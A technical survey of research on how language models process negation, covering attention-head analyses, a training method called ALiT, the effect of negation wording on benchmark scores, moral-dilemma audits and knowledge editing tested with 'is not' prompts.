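To find out why negation fails, Yoon and colleagues strengthened these changes in cases where a model had repeated its answer. In Gemma 3-12B, removing what selected heads copied from words like "Spain" reduced repetition from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the changes in the neurons reduced it to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. In the other three models, doing both reduced it to between 54.3% and 66.7%. A correction that is too weak therefore explains some failures, but more than half of the repeated answers remained in every model even with a much stronger correction.

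In the unnegated questions, the selected heads gave the original answer no more support in cases that failed once "not" was added than in cases that succeeded. The team had expected retrieval of the original answer to be stronger in the failures, which would have explained why models repeat answers they are confident about.

### Suppression or construction?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models mainly build a representation of "not Y", and that this process works but late attention often overrides it. According to Yoon and colleagues, models suppress the original answer and promote a default answer of the same kind, such as "Paris", without using the original answer to work out what to exclude. In this account, the process itself fails when the suppression is too weak or the default is the answer to avoid.

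Part of this disagreement may come from the prompts. "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" contains the word "amphibian", so the model can combine it with "not" directly. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't contain "Madrid", so the model would have to retrieve that word before it could represent what is excluded. The negated phrases also differ in how much they narrow the answer. "Not a gas" leaves few familiar possibilities, and "solid" is an obvious one, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world and gives no reason to choose Paris.

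Earlier evidence for suppression comes from a task where the words to avoid are in the text. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) had models list several correct answers, such as the cities of a country. The models first raised all the answers and then suppressed those they had already given. Attention can find these answers in the list, but it can't do the same for "Madrid", which doesn't appear in the negated question.

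Zhou and colleagues tested base models, while Yoon and colleagues tested assistants and drew their most detailed results from Gemma 3-12B. Only Llama 3.1-8B appeared in both studies, as a base model in the first and an assistant in the second. Both teams found that negation has a large effect around layer 14 of that model, so training it as an assistant doesn't seem to have moved this processing very far. But neither team compared suppression and construction in both versions.

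The methods also favour different conclusions. Zhou and colleagues looked for suppression among the words whose logits attention lowers after the negated prompt. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of "Madrid" after the original question and only 1 after the negated one. Their method would miss this change because the head still raises "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues compared the two prompts, so their method would detect it. The 30% figure for suppression may therefore be too low.

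The two teams may have described some of the same heads. If "not" only partly switches off a head that normally retrieves a fact, the head would still make the original answer more likely. Zhou and colleagues' method would identify it as a shortcut head, and Yoon and colleagues' method would identify it as a retrieval head with too little suppression. Disabling the late attention in Yoon and colleagues' failed cases could be a simple way to check this.

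A test of construction should vary what the negation excludes. If attention raises "America" after "not in Asia", the model may have computed which places remain, or "America" may be its default answer. If it computes the remaining places, attention should raise something else after "not in America". Yoon and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their questions. Within a category such as cities, "not" shifted the model's preferences in a similar direction even when the original answers differed, and this direction favoured the answer the model gave most often to negated questions. This is good evidence that the models they studied rely on default answers, but it doesn't show what happens with prompts like the amphibian one.

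*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept remained readable from a model's vectors even when the prompt told the model to suppress it. The concept was harder to detect than when the prompt simply mentioned it, but much easier than when the prompt left it out. A model could in principle use this information to work out what to avoid, but a researcher's ability to read it doesn't mean that the model uses it.

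### A small model, GPT-2

Al Mofael and colleagues did a similar analysis of GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers. They patched values from affirmative sentences into negated ones and found the largest effects in layers 4 to 6, especially in head 11 of layer 5 and head 4 of layer 4. Disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect. Attention in the middle of the network matters most, as it does in the larger models.

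It is less clear what these heads do. Disabling them raised the team's Negation Effect Score on its own sentences, meaning the target word became less likely after the negation. Al Mofael and colleagues count this as weaker sensitivity to "not", although making "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is not" would be an improvement. They suggest that the heads may favour affirmative statements, so disabling them could help the model handle the negation correctly. If so, inserting the heads' values from the affirmative sentence should make the target word more likely and lower the score, but the score rose further.

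On xNot360, a separate collection of 360 sentence pairs, disabling the heads lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting the affirmative values raised it to 0.764. These changes are tiny, and disabling the heads had the opposite effect on the team's own sentences. The study helps locate the calculation in GPT-2 Small, but it can't show whether the calculation involves suppression or construction.

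### Training a model to change its answer

Yoon and colleagues based a training method on their account of the failures, and their comparison with other methods shows how easily a model can learn to pass the test. They trained copies of Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 question pairs from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, then tested the copies on other PopQA questions and on the five remaining question sets. All the methods also penalised changes to the model's answers to questions without negation.

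Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give a specified alternative taken from another question of the same type. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", the alternative could be "Paris" or "Cairo". Unlikelihood training only made the original answer less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer the alternative to the original answer. The team called its own method Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT.

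The table gives the results on PopQA. "Right kind" is the category preservation rate. Diversity is 100% minus the most common answer's share, averaged over question types.

| Training | Answer change rate | Right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% |
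| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% |

DPO had a perfect answer change rate, but fewer than half of its new answers were of the right kind, probably because DPO rewards only the difference in likelihood between two answers. A model can increase that difference by making "Madrid" extremely unlikely without making "Paris" likely, and it can then answer with a word that isn't a city.

Supervised fine-tuning kept the answers to the right kind, but a diversity of 8.0% means that a single answer made up about 92% of the replies to a typical type of question. This may be partly because the team always took the model's most probable answer. The training drew its alternatives evenly from many possible answers, so a model that learned this perfectly would give them all nearly equal probabilities. Even a very small difference in probability would then produce the same answer every time. Random sampling would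 show whether the model had really lost its other answers.

The model usually repeats its original answer when the answer it should avoid is the one it already favours. Supervised fine-tuning raised the answer change rate from 53.2% to 94.8% when the original answer differed from the favoured one, but lowered it from 34.2% to 18.8% when the two were the same.

ALiT instead enlarges the change that "not" already causes in the model. For each training pair, the team calculated the untrained model's logits for the first word of the answer, $z(x)$ for the original question and $z(x^{\text{neg}})$ for the negated one. They then extended the change by a factor $\beta$:

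$$\tilde{z}(\beta) = z(x) + \beta\left[z(x^{\text{neg}}) - z(x)\right], \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

They chose the smallest $\beta$ for which some other word's logit exceeded the original answer's by at least $\alpha m$, where $m$ is the gap between the top two logits on the original question and measures the model's confidence. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and capped $\beta$ at 20.

Suppose that "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, so "Madrid" leads by $m = 4$. Adding "not" lowers "Madrid" to 8 and raises "Paris" to 7, but "Madrid" still wins. If these changes are multiplied by $\beta$, "Paris" leads by $-4 + 3\beta$, which reaches 4 when $\beta$ is about 2.7. The target logits are then about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". The correction is stronger when the original answer is more confident. If "Madrid" had started at 14, with the same changes, $m$ would be 8 and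 $\beta$ would have to be about 5.3.

The team converted the target logits into probabilities $\tilde{p}$ and trained the model to match them by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^{\text{neg}}) \,\|\, \tilde{p}\right) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the target. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$ penalizes the model for changing its answers to questions without negation, and the team set the weight of this penalty, $\lambda$, to 4.

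On the five question sets not used for training, ALiT raised the answer change rate from 46.9% to 85.0%, and 97.6% of the new answers were of the right kind. Accuracy on the original questions barely changed, and the average over four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. DPO changed 99.2% of answers on these sets, but only 52.6% of the new answers were of the right kind.

It is uncertain how much ALiT reduces the reliance on favourites. Yoon and colleagues report that the answer change rate rose to 67.1% when the original answer differed from the favourite and to 40.2% when they were the same. But ALiT's overall rates were 96.6% and 85.0%, and an overall rate can't be higher than the rates of both groups that make it up. Either the two sets of figures come from different data or one contains an error.

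The five other question sets use the same odd style of question and the same ways of expressing negation as the training data, so ALiT may only have taught Gemma to take an unexpected "not" literally.

None of these measures tests whether the model has worked out what the negation excludes. A model could learn the rule "find the usual answer and give another one of the same kind". This rule works whenever the original question has one correct answer but can fail when it has several.

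## How much does the result depend on the way the negation is worded?

The wording can greatly change a score. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, 29 models averaged 52.3% on questions negated with a prefix, as in "incorrect", and 33.6% on the same questions negated with "not". But two negated wordings can differ in meaning, and then a model may be right to answer them differently.

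### Ways of expressing negation

The table shows the sentence "The guest was happy" under the main forms of negation in English. The last column gives the relation between each new sentence and the original.

| Form | Example | Relation to "The guest was happy" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | The guest was not happy. | Contradictory |
| "n't" | The guest wasn't happy. | Contradictory |
| "by no means" | The guest was by no means happy. | Contradictory, with more emphasis |
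| "never" | The guest was never happy. | Contrary: she may have been happy at some other time |
| "no", "nobody" | Nobody was happy. | Contrary: someone else may have been happy |
| Affix | The guest was unhappy. | Contrary: she may have been neither |
| Antonym | The guest was miserable. | Contrary: she may have been neither |
| Negation built into a word | The guest denied being happy. | Neither: both are true if she was lying |
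| Approximate negative | The guest was hardly happy. | Close to "not happy", but less definite |
| Double negation | The guest was not unhappy. | Neither: both are true if she was happy |

Only the first three forms reliably reverse the truth of the original. If a tester replaces "not happy" with "unhappy" and expects the same answer, a careful reader may disagree. An unhappy person is not happy, but an indifferent person is neither happy nor unhappy. Ordinary usage blurs the difference, because people often say "I'm not happy" to mean "I'm unhappy."

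Some negative affixes mean the same as "not" instead of producing a contrary. For example, "invalid" means "not valid", because an argument must be one or the other. Two negations cancel only when there is no third possibility, so "not invalid" means "valid", but someone who is "not unhappy" may be happy or indifferent.

Words with built-in negation differ in what they imply. "The guest failed to arrive" means that she didn't arrive, and also suggests that someone expected her or that she tried. "The guest left without paying" denies that she paid but not that she left. "The guest denied paying" reports only what she claimed, not whether she paid.

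Approximate negatives such as "hardly" complicate yes/no questions. If hardly anyone came to the party, the answer to "Did anyone come?" is probably "yes, a few", whereas if nobody came, the answer is "no". A test that expects the same answer in both cases would mark one of these answers wrong.

The position of the negation matters as well as the choice of word. "All the students did not pass", like "Everybody didn't leave", can mean either that none did or that not all did. If 20 of 30 students passed, the first meaning is false and the second is true. A tester should instead use "None of the students passed" or "Not all the students passed", which each have only one of these meanings.

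### Tests with many kinds of negation

Ravichander and colleagues' Wikipedia passages contain 219 different negation cues, including verbs such as "avoid", nouns such as "absence", prepositions such as "without" and the conjunction "lest". The test set has 75 cues that never appear in the training set, so a model can't do well on them just by memorising how each cue affected the answers during training.

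The edits to the passages vary the wording too. In some paraphrases, workers replaced the negated word with a synonym, such as "uncommon" with "rare". In one edit of scope, the original passage says that both selling alcohol and transporting it outside the home became illegal, and the edited passage says that selling it became illegal but transporting it remained legal. Both versions contain the word "illegal", but in the second it applies only to selling. In another edit of scope, the original passage reports that tests found a man illiterate, and the edited passage keeps the word but says that people wrongly assumed he was illiterate.

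Rewording the negation seems to have had little effect on the best model, since its consistency on pairs with a paraphrase was close to its overall accuracy. The model was much less consistent when the scope of the negation changed, so scope mattered more than wording.

The model's errors don't all come from negation. In one passage, Benjamin Disraeli dislikes the fact that his family was "of no great distinction", and the question is whether a biography exploring his middle-class upbringing would have flattered him. To answer it, a reader must understand "no great distinction" and know how vain people react to having such a background described. The advantage of these passages is that their negations come from real writing, so nobody would mistake them for slips.

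Workers' edits could also leave clues to the right answer. To check, Ravichander and colleagues trained a BERT model to guess the type of edit from the passage alone, and it did only slightly better than chance. The advantage came mostly from recognising passages where the negation had been removed.

*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2026) tests whether a model can distinguish the negation of a whole sentence from negations of only one part, other kinds of contradiction, and paraphrases. For example, the negation of "The guest who ordered soup was happy" is "The guest who ordered soup was not happy". "The guest who did not order soup was happy" also contains "not", but it is about a different guest. "The guest who ordered soup was miserable" conflicts with the original without containing "not". A model that only looks for a negation cue can't tell the correct negation from the sentence about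 a different guest, and would miss the conflict in the sentence with "miserable".

Two other collections appeared in 2023. García-Ferrero and colleagues built one of about 400,000 sentences. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, they found that models relied on superficial cues and that further training helped but did not fully solve the problem. The other, ScoNe by She and colleagues, tests reasoning about negation both in models trained further on the task and in models given only examples in the prompt.

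### Negation inside a word

Affixes might be hard for a language model because it processes text as tokens, which needn't match the meaningful parts of a word. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could split "unlikely" into "un" and "likely", but it could also keep the word whole or split it at a point unrelated to its meaning. In the last two cases, no token corresponds to the negative "un-".

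Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, compared models with different tokenizers to see how much the way a word is divided affects the detection of negation. They found some mismatches between how accurately a tokenizer divided words and how well the model detected the negation, but on the whole the models reliably recognised the meaning of words with negative affixes. A model can presumably learn what "unlikely" means from the sentences that contain it, as it does with "rare", even if the tokenizer doesn't isolate the prefix.

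A model that recognises a word like "invalid" as negative may still draw the wrong conclusion from it in a longer text, because it also has to work out what follows from, say, a patent being invalid.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The probability benchmark from the start of this section compares affixes and "not" directly. Each prompt gives one or two facts and asks whether a conclusion follows. In one example, the fact is "Savir must be at the party", and the question is "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The answer is "yes", but it becomes "no" if "false" replaces "true". The team wrote each question in five ways and averaged the accuracy over all 29 models.

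| Question, plain or negated | Plain | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true/false that…? | 71.0% | 58.4% |
| Is it probable/not probable that…? | 71.4% | 56.5% |
| Is it correct/incorrect that…? | 69.9% | 56.0% |
| Is it valid/invalid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | 48.8% |
| Does it follow/not follow that…? | 67.7% | 29.2% |

Rewording the plain question changed the score by less than 4 points, while rewording the negated question changed it by 29. The lowest score, for "Does it not follow that…?", was far below the 50% expected by chance, so the models weren't simply guessing.

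The team then tested whether "not" was responsible by adding the questions "Is it not correct that…?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that…?". These match the "incorrect" and "invalid" questions except that they use "not" instead of the prefix "in-". Each model answered 2,400 questions of each kind. Of the 29 models, 25 did better with the prefix, and the other four did better with "not" by less than 5 points.

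This comparison is problematic because people use "Is it not correct that…?" to ask for agreement. Someone who asks "Is it not correct that you were there?" expects "yes" from a person who was there. The team notes this ambiguity and concludes that it confuses the models. But confusion would produce a score of about 50% on average, and the strongest models scored much lower. Their answers seem to follow the everyday reading, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

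We can check this by marking the same answers again under the everyday reading. Each question has two possible answers, so if a model answers every question "yes" or "no", its new score is 100% minus the old one. The table gives the new scores for the six models with the largest gaps. The last row shows a program that always answers "yes", a useful comparison because 11 of the 15 question templates have valid conclusions.

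| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" | The same "not" answers, under the everyday reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 66.6% | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| Always "yes" | 26.7% | 26.7% | 73.3% |

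Under the everyday reading, five of the six models do at least as well on the "not" questions as on the prefix questions. Gemma 4 31B is the exception, and may have switched between the two readings.

The best models did not always agree, although doing so would also produce a high score here. Gemma 4 12B answered "yes" to 75.6% of the "not" questions. From this rate and its accuracy, we can calculate that it said "yes" to about 92% of the valid conclusions and only 30% of the invalid ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures are about 81% and 26%. Both models still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions, but answered as if the question had no "not" in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to about 96% of the valid conclusions and 54% of the invalid ones, so a tendency to agree explains more of its result.

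"Does it not follow that…?" also invites agreement, and a model that is better at understanding conversation should be more likely to treat it as a request for agreement. That would explain why the three models at or near the top by this benchmark's measures scored at least 60 points lower on that question than on the other negated ones. The explanation fits less well with "Is it not probable that…?", which can also invite agreement but on which the models averaged 56.5%. Perhaps "not probable" is easier to read as a unit meaning "improbable", but the benchmark doesn't test this.

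Nobody gave these questions to people, so we don't know how many would answer as the models did. The team also turned off step-by-step reasoning where it could and counted only the first word of the answer, which left no room for an explanation of how the model had interpreted the question. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by presenting a statement such as "It is not correct that Savir might be at the party" and asking whether it is true or false.

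The same benchmark includes a double negation that doesn't have this problem. Models are told that Savir is probably going to be at the party, then asked whether it is true that "it is not probable that Savir will not be at the party". Averaged over the five ways of asking, they were right about 75% of the time, compared with about 95% for the simpler conclusion that Savir might be at the party. When the double-negation question itself was also negated, making three negations, accuracy fell to about 41%. These percentages are calculated from each template's average accuracy and the reported gap between plain and negated questions. Many people would also lose track of three negations, and the team notes that a competent reasoner could dispute the double-negation rule itself.

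### Finding the cue and its scope

Another approach is to ask a model where the negation is. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) had two small models find the negation cue in sentences from online reviews. In a separate task, they marked the cue and had the models find its scope, meaning the words it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". The models saw ten solved examples but no instructions, and they gave their answers about scope in four different formats. The last column shows simple baselines, which the researchers included to check whether a model was doing more than following a shortcut.

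| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cue | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the cue and its scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each token 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Qwen3-4B's results show how much the answer format matters. The model copied out the scope correctly for 76.0% of the sentences, which requires stopping at the right word, but it gave the right last word for only 32.6%. It must therefore have been able to find the end of the scope in some of the sentences where it gave the wrong last word. Ten examples without instructions probably didn't make clear that the task was to give the last word of the scope. The score of zero in the final row probably reflects difficulty with producing exactly one digit per token.

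The cue results are poor for such an easy task. The sentences contain only three cues, "not", "no" and "n't", and neither model beat the baseline. But both models are small, and GPT-J-6B dates from 2021, so these scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would do. The data also leave out sentences where the scope comes before the cue, as in "ten years in age difference is nothing".

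Yanaka and Yamamoto also averaged the internal values that the solved examples produced, then inserted the average while the model processed a sentence with no examples before it. Among sentences that the model had handled correctly with examples, this made it find the cue (the negation word) in about 80% to 90% of cases, but the scope (what the negation applies to) in at most half. The models therefore seem to form a more usable internal representation of the task of finding the cue than of the task of finding its scope.

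### "Never", "by no means" and "not"

Yoon and colleagues, who found that recent models often repeat their answers, wrote each question with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They don't report a separate answer change rate for each, but their checks and their analysis of Gemma 3-12B both suggest the wording matters.

When GPT-5.6 Luna checked the 126,756 draft questions, it rejected 21,426 because the negation didn't simply reverse the original statement, and 84.3% of those used "never". The team had written four versions of each question, so GPT-5.6 Luna rejected about 57% of the "never" questions for this reason and only 3.5% of the others. The reason it usually gave was that "never" adds a claim about time. Calcutta is not the capital of India, but it was the capital of British India until 1911, so it is a good answer to the question with "not" but a doubtful one when the question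 uses "never".

Some of these rejections may have been too strict. When three members of the team judged a sample by the same criterion, they all agreed on 77.1% of the questions overall and on 71.1% of those with "never". So they found the other expressions only a little easier to judge.

The rejections also reduced the share of questions containing "never", from a quarter of the drafts to at most 13% of the questions the team kept. The published answer change rates therefore mainly describe the other three expressions.

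On 150 of 400 factual questions (37.5%), Gemma 3-12B changed its answer with some wordings of the negation and repeated it with others. Random sampling can't explain this, because the team always used the model's most probable answer.

If the outcome for each wording didn't depend on the question, we would expect about two-thirds of the questions to have mixed results, given how often this model changed its answers on the two collections they came from. The observed share is well below that, so some questions are harder than others regardless of wording. But a tester who used only one wording would have classified many of the 150 questions differently if they had chosen another.

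### Negation in other languages

Changing the language also changes the form of the negation. Vrabcová and colleagues used an automatic translator to turn their English statements into Czech, German and Ukrainian. One statement was "A man isn't eating pb and j" (peanut butter and jelly). The Czech translation adds the prefix "ne-" to the verb, giving "nejí". The German puts "kein", meaning "no", before the food, and the Ukrainian puts the separate word "не" before the verb. The Czech test is therefore partly a test of affixes, although the English sentences used a form of "not".

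They found no statistically significant differences between the languages in how well models handled negation, and the type of text mattered more than the language. They say in their abstract that both accuracy and robustness to negation depend on the language, but their tests don't support this.

Translation can also introduce errors that look like failures to handle negation. In the Ukrainian version of the sentence above, the man isn't eating "ice cream with soy beans", a mistranslation that appeared only when the sentence was negated. The team checked 600 rows of each translated dataset, but a few such errors could remain in the rest. If they occur in only some languages, they could hide a real difference or create a false one.

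### Choosing the wordings for a test

A test that adds only "not" to plain statements supports conclusions about "not" in plain statements. The results probably extend to "n't", which has the same meaning, but a direct comparison is needed to confirm this. They don't extend to questions such as "Is it not correct that…?", where "not" often has a different function. They also don't show whether a model would notice that "illegal" applies to less of a passage after an edit, or that "not unhappy" doesn't mean "happy". We also can't assume that less common forms are harder, since models did better with "incorrect" than with "not correct".

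Adding more questions with the same wording doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a tester writes $n$ questions, divides them among $F$ wordings and measures an average accuracy of $p$. If the wordings are a random sample of those the tester could have used, and accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the average is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{F} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

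For the five negated questions in the probability benchmark, $\sigma$ is about 12 percentage points. With one wording and 10,000 questions, the standard error is still about 12 points, even though the second term contributes only about half a point. With five wordings, the standard error falls to about 5.4 points. These are rough estimates, because five wordings are too few to estimate $\sigma$ well.

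To compare wordings fairly, a tester should write every question in every wording, so that one wording doesn't get the easier questions. The tester then needs to check the correct answer for each version, because "never" or "unhappy" may change it. If one version of a question fails the check, the tester can drop the whole question or give each wording a fixed weight in the average. Otherwise, rejecting versions will change how much each wording counts toward the average, as happened with "never".

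The weights should depend on the purpose of the test. To predict how a model will perform on news articles, a tester could weight each form by how often it occurs in them. For finding weaknesses, the score on the worst form is more useful than any average. In the probability benchmark, the average score over the five negated questions is 49.8%, but the score for "Does it not follow that…?" is 29.2%.

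When several wordings mean the same thing, a tester can also report how consistent the model is across them. By that measure, Gemma 3-12B would fail all 150 questions on which its result depended on the wording, including those where it repeated its answer for only one of the four wordings.

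## What faults has a negated version exposed that ordinary accuracy hid?

A model can answer a set of questions well and still give the same answers when the questions, or the texts they are based on, are changed to state the opposite. Negated versions have exposed such faults in models' moral judgments, in methods for changing the facts a model gives, in answers to questions about a story, and in programs that grade other programs' writing. The word "not" accounts for less of these faults than the first reports suggested.

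### Moral dilemmas

*When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) is the January version of an audit they later revised as *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven fields such as medicine and finance. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Each model read the dilemma with a proposal, such as "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery" or the same sentence with "should not", and had to reply "agree" or "disagree".

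In the abstract, Elkins and Chun reported that open-source models "endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time". The models in question were the four small ones, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, that failed the complement test by agreeing with about 24% of the "should" proposals and only 23% of the "should not" ones. The scoring rule counts agreement with "should" as support for the act, and it also counts disagreement with "should not" as support for the act:

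$$\text{support after "should not"} = 1 - 0.23 = 0.77$$

So 77% is the share of replies that rejected "They should not".

Finding the inconsistency required the negated version. On the "should" proposals alone, the small models looked almost the same as the American commercial ones, which agreed 25% of the time. The table gives the share of replies that agreed with each proposal, calculated from the published support rates. The last two rows are the compound proposals, which also mention the goal of the act.

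| Proposal | Chinese commercial | American commercial | Small open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| They should not do it | 79% | 66% | 23% |
| They should reach the goal even if it means doing it | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| They should not reach the goal if it means doing it | 56% | 43% | 0% |

In the January version of their paper, Elkins and Chun sometimes misread their own scale. The scoring already accounts for "not", so a coherent model should show the same support after "should" and "should not". When the Chinese models' support fell from 37% to 21%, Elkins and Chun described this as movement in the right direction, although any change is an error on this scale. They made the opposite mistake with a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably holds both terrorists and civilians. The small models' support for firing was 100% with either wording,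 which Elkins and Chun took as a sign that the models had ignored "not". In fact, the models always agreed that the soldier should fire and never agreed that he should not, which is an alarming but consistent view. The revision corrects a similar error about a medical dilemma, where the commercial models' support fell from 41% to 7%. It describes this result as unstable, where the January version called it nearly correct.

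For the revised version, people read a sample of the replies, including the short explanation that followed each decision. Of the replies scored as support for an act, 38.2% did not really support it. In 13% of all the replies they coded, the explanation contradicted the decision. Genuine support after negated proposals was between 32% and 36% in every group of models. Averaged over the two negated proposals, the scoring rule gives about 33% for the Chinese models, which matches the human coding, but about 89% for the small models. Most of the apparent difference between the groups therefore came from the scoring.

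The human coding shows that the small models seldom favoured the robbery or the other acts, but it doesn't show that they understood "not". A model that overlooked the "not" in "They should not rob the store" would disagree, then explain that robbery is wrong. The coders would correctly record that it didn't support the robbery, but its decision would still be a mistake. The reply format may also have contributed to such mistakes, because it required the decision before the explanation and offered no way to reject both options or decline to choose.

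#### What the compound proposals add

The compound proposals test more than negation. For the repairman, they are "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" and "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store". The scoring counts disagreement with the second sentence as support for the robbery. But a person could disagree with it because they think parents should not give up on their child, and still hope the parents find the money some other way. The first sentence also has "even if" where the second has only "if".

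The agreement rates suggest that the small models at least partly processed the negation in the compound proposals, although in January Elkins and Chun interpreted their 100% score on the negated version as a complete failure to do so. A model that ignored "not" would agree with the two compound proposals about equally often. The small models agreed with 31% of one and none of the other, so something in the negated version had a large effect on them, perhaps the suggestion that someone should not save a child. The human coding fits this reading, because 45.6% of the replies scored as support on these proposals opposed the act or refused to judge it. The abstract's "317% increase" compares the 100% with the 24% for the plain "should" proposals, so it combines the effect of "not" with the effect of mentioning the goal.

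The negated versions exposed a serious inconsistency in the American models' answers about the repairman, which is harder to explain. The models rejected "They should not rob the store" in 98% of replies, yet always agreed that he should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. Neither ignoring "not" nor a habit of disagreeing can explain both answers. Sympathy for the father might explain the first answer but not the second. The negated versions don't show what caused the inconsistency.

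#### Reasoning, rankings and prohibitions

Elkins and Chun ranked the models by a Negation Sensitivity Index, which is the highest support rate across the four proposals minus the lowest. Random variation pushes this index up, because the difference between the highest and lowest values can't be negative. With 30 replies to each proposal, a perfectly stable model that supported an act half the time would average about 0.19 on that dilemma. In January, Gemini-3-Flash scored exactly 0.00 and was the only model in the safest of three proposed certification tiers. In the revision, its score is 0.18, or 0.07 after correcting for this bias. Elkins and Chun now present the tiers only as examples of triggers for an organisation's own reviews.

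Reasoning before answering seems to help. Grok-4.1 scored 0.20 on the index with reasoning and 0.47 without it, where lower is better (the January figures were 0.23 and 0.48). This compares only one pair of models from one company. The index also covers all four proposals, so the improvement may have come from the compound proposals rather than from better handling of "not".

The versions differ most in their account of what the audit tested. In the January abstract, Elkins and Chun wrote that many models "interpret negated instructions as affirmations", and concluded that models unable to distinguish "do X" from "do not X" should not make autonomous decisions in high-stakes settings. But they had only asked models for opinions on what someone else should do, and had never instructed them to do or not do those things. In the revision, they write that the results illustrate "unstable judgment,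 not disobeyed commands", and leave compliance with instructions to later work.

A test of compliance would give a model a rule, such as "Do not approve loans without proof of income", and count how many loans it approved without that proof. Mann and colleagues studied instructions not to mention a word, which are closer to a real prohibition, but avoiding a word is a different task from declining to take an action.

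### Facts edited into a model

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in a trained model without retraining it. It gives the tester a clearer standard than a moral dilemma does, because the tester chooses the fact the model should give. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the actress Danielle Darrieux, whose mother tongue the model gives as French. The edit should change this answer to "English".

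The nine methods they tested all work in roughly the same way. A method first finds the token that most influences the answer, usually the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". It then finds the layer where changing that token's vector has the most effect on the answer, and searches for a vector $m$ that makes the model predict "English". Finally, it adjusts some of the model's parameters, $W$, by a small amount $\Delta$, so that the existing input $k$ at that point produces the new vector:

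$$(W + \Delta)k \approx m$$

Researchers usually judge such an edit by whether the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". Liu and colleagues added prompts ending in "is not", where "English" would contradict the edit. They also taught the model the reverse edit, that her mother tongue is not English. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the new word after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, one of the nine methods, on four collections of facts.

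| Facts | Edited with "is", tested with "is" | Edited with "is", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 96.0% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 89.8% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 64.2% | 36.2% |

The usual test covers only the column with "is" in both places, where the method looks very successful on three of the four collections. The other columns suggest that the edit mostly linked the name to the word. On Multi-Counterfact, the model usually answered "English" even after an edit saying that her mother tongue was not English.

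The design of the methods helps explain this. These models read from left to right, so the vector for "Darrieux" can't contain information about whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore pushes the model equally strongly towards "English" in both cases, and only the model's later processing of "not" can counteract it.

However, the same is true of facts that a model learned in ordinary training, and Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models completed the negated prompts. For a rough comparison, Yoon and colleagues found in 2026 that unedited Llama 3.1-8B repeated about 71% of its correct answers when a question was negated. Dividing the table's 73.1% by 95.6% gives 76% for the edited facts. The models and prompts differ, but the similarity suggests that a model may handle "not" much the same way for edited facts as for ordinary ones. If so, the test exposed a weakness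 in the model more than a fault in the editing.

There is another reason to test the unedited model. If it gives French as Darrieux's mother tongue, "is not English" is true and natural, so it might have produced "English" after "is not" without any edit. Comparing the two words' probabilities is more informative, because under the edit "French" makes the negated sentence true and "English" makes it false. On Multi-Counterfact, the edited Llama gave the new word a higher probability than the old one after "is not" in 94.6% of cases, but this result also needs a figure from the unedited model for comparison.

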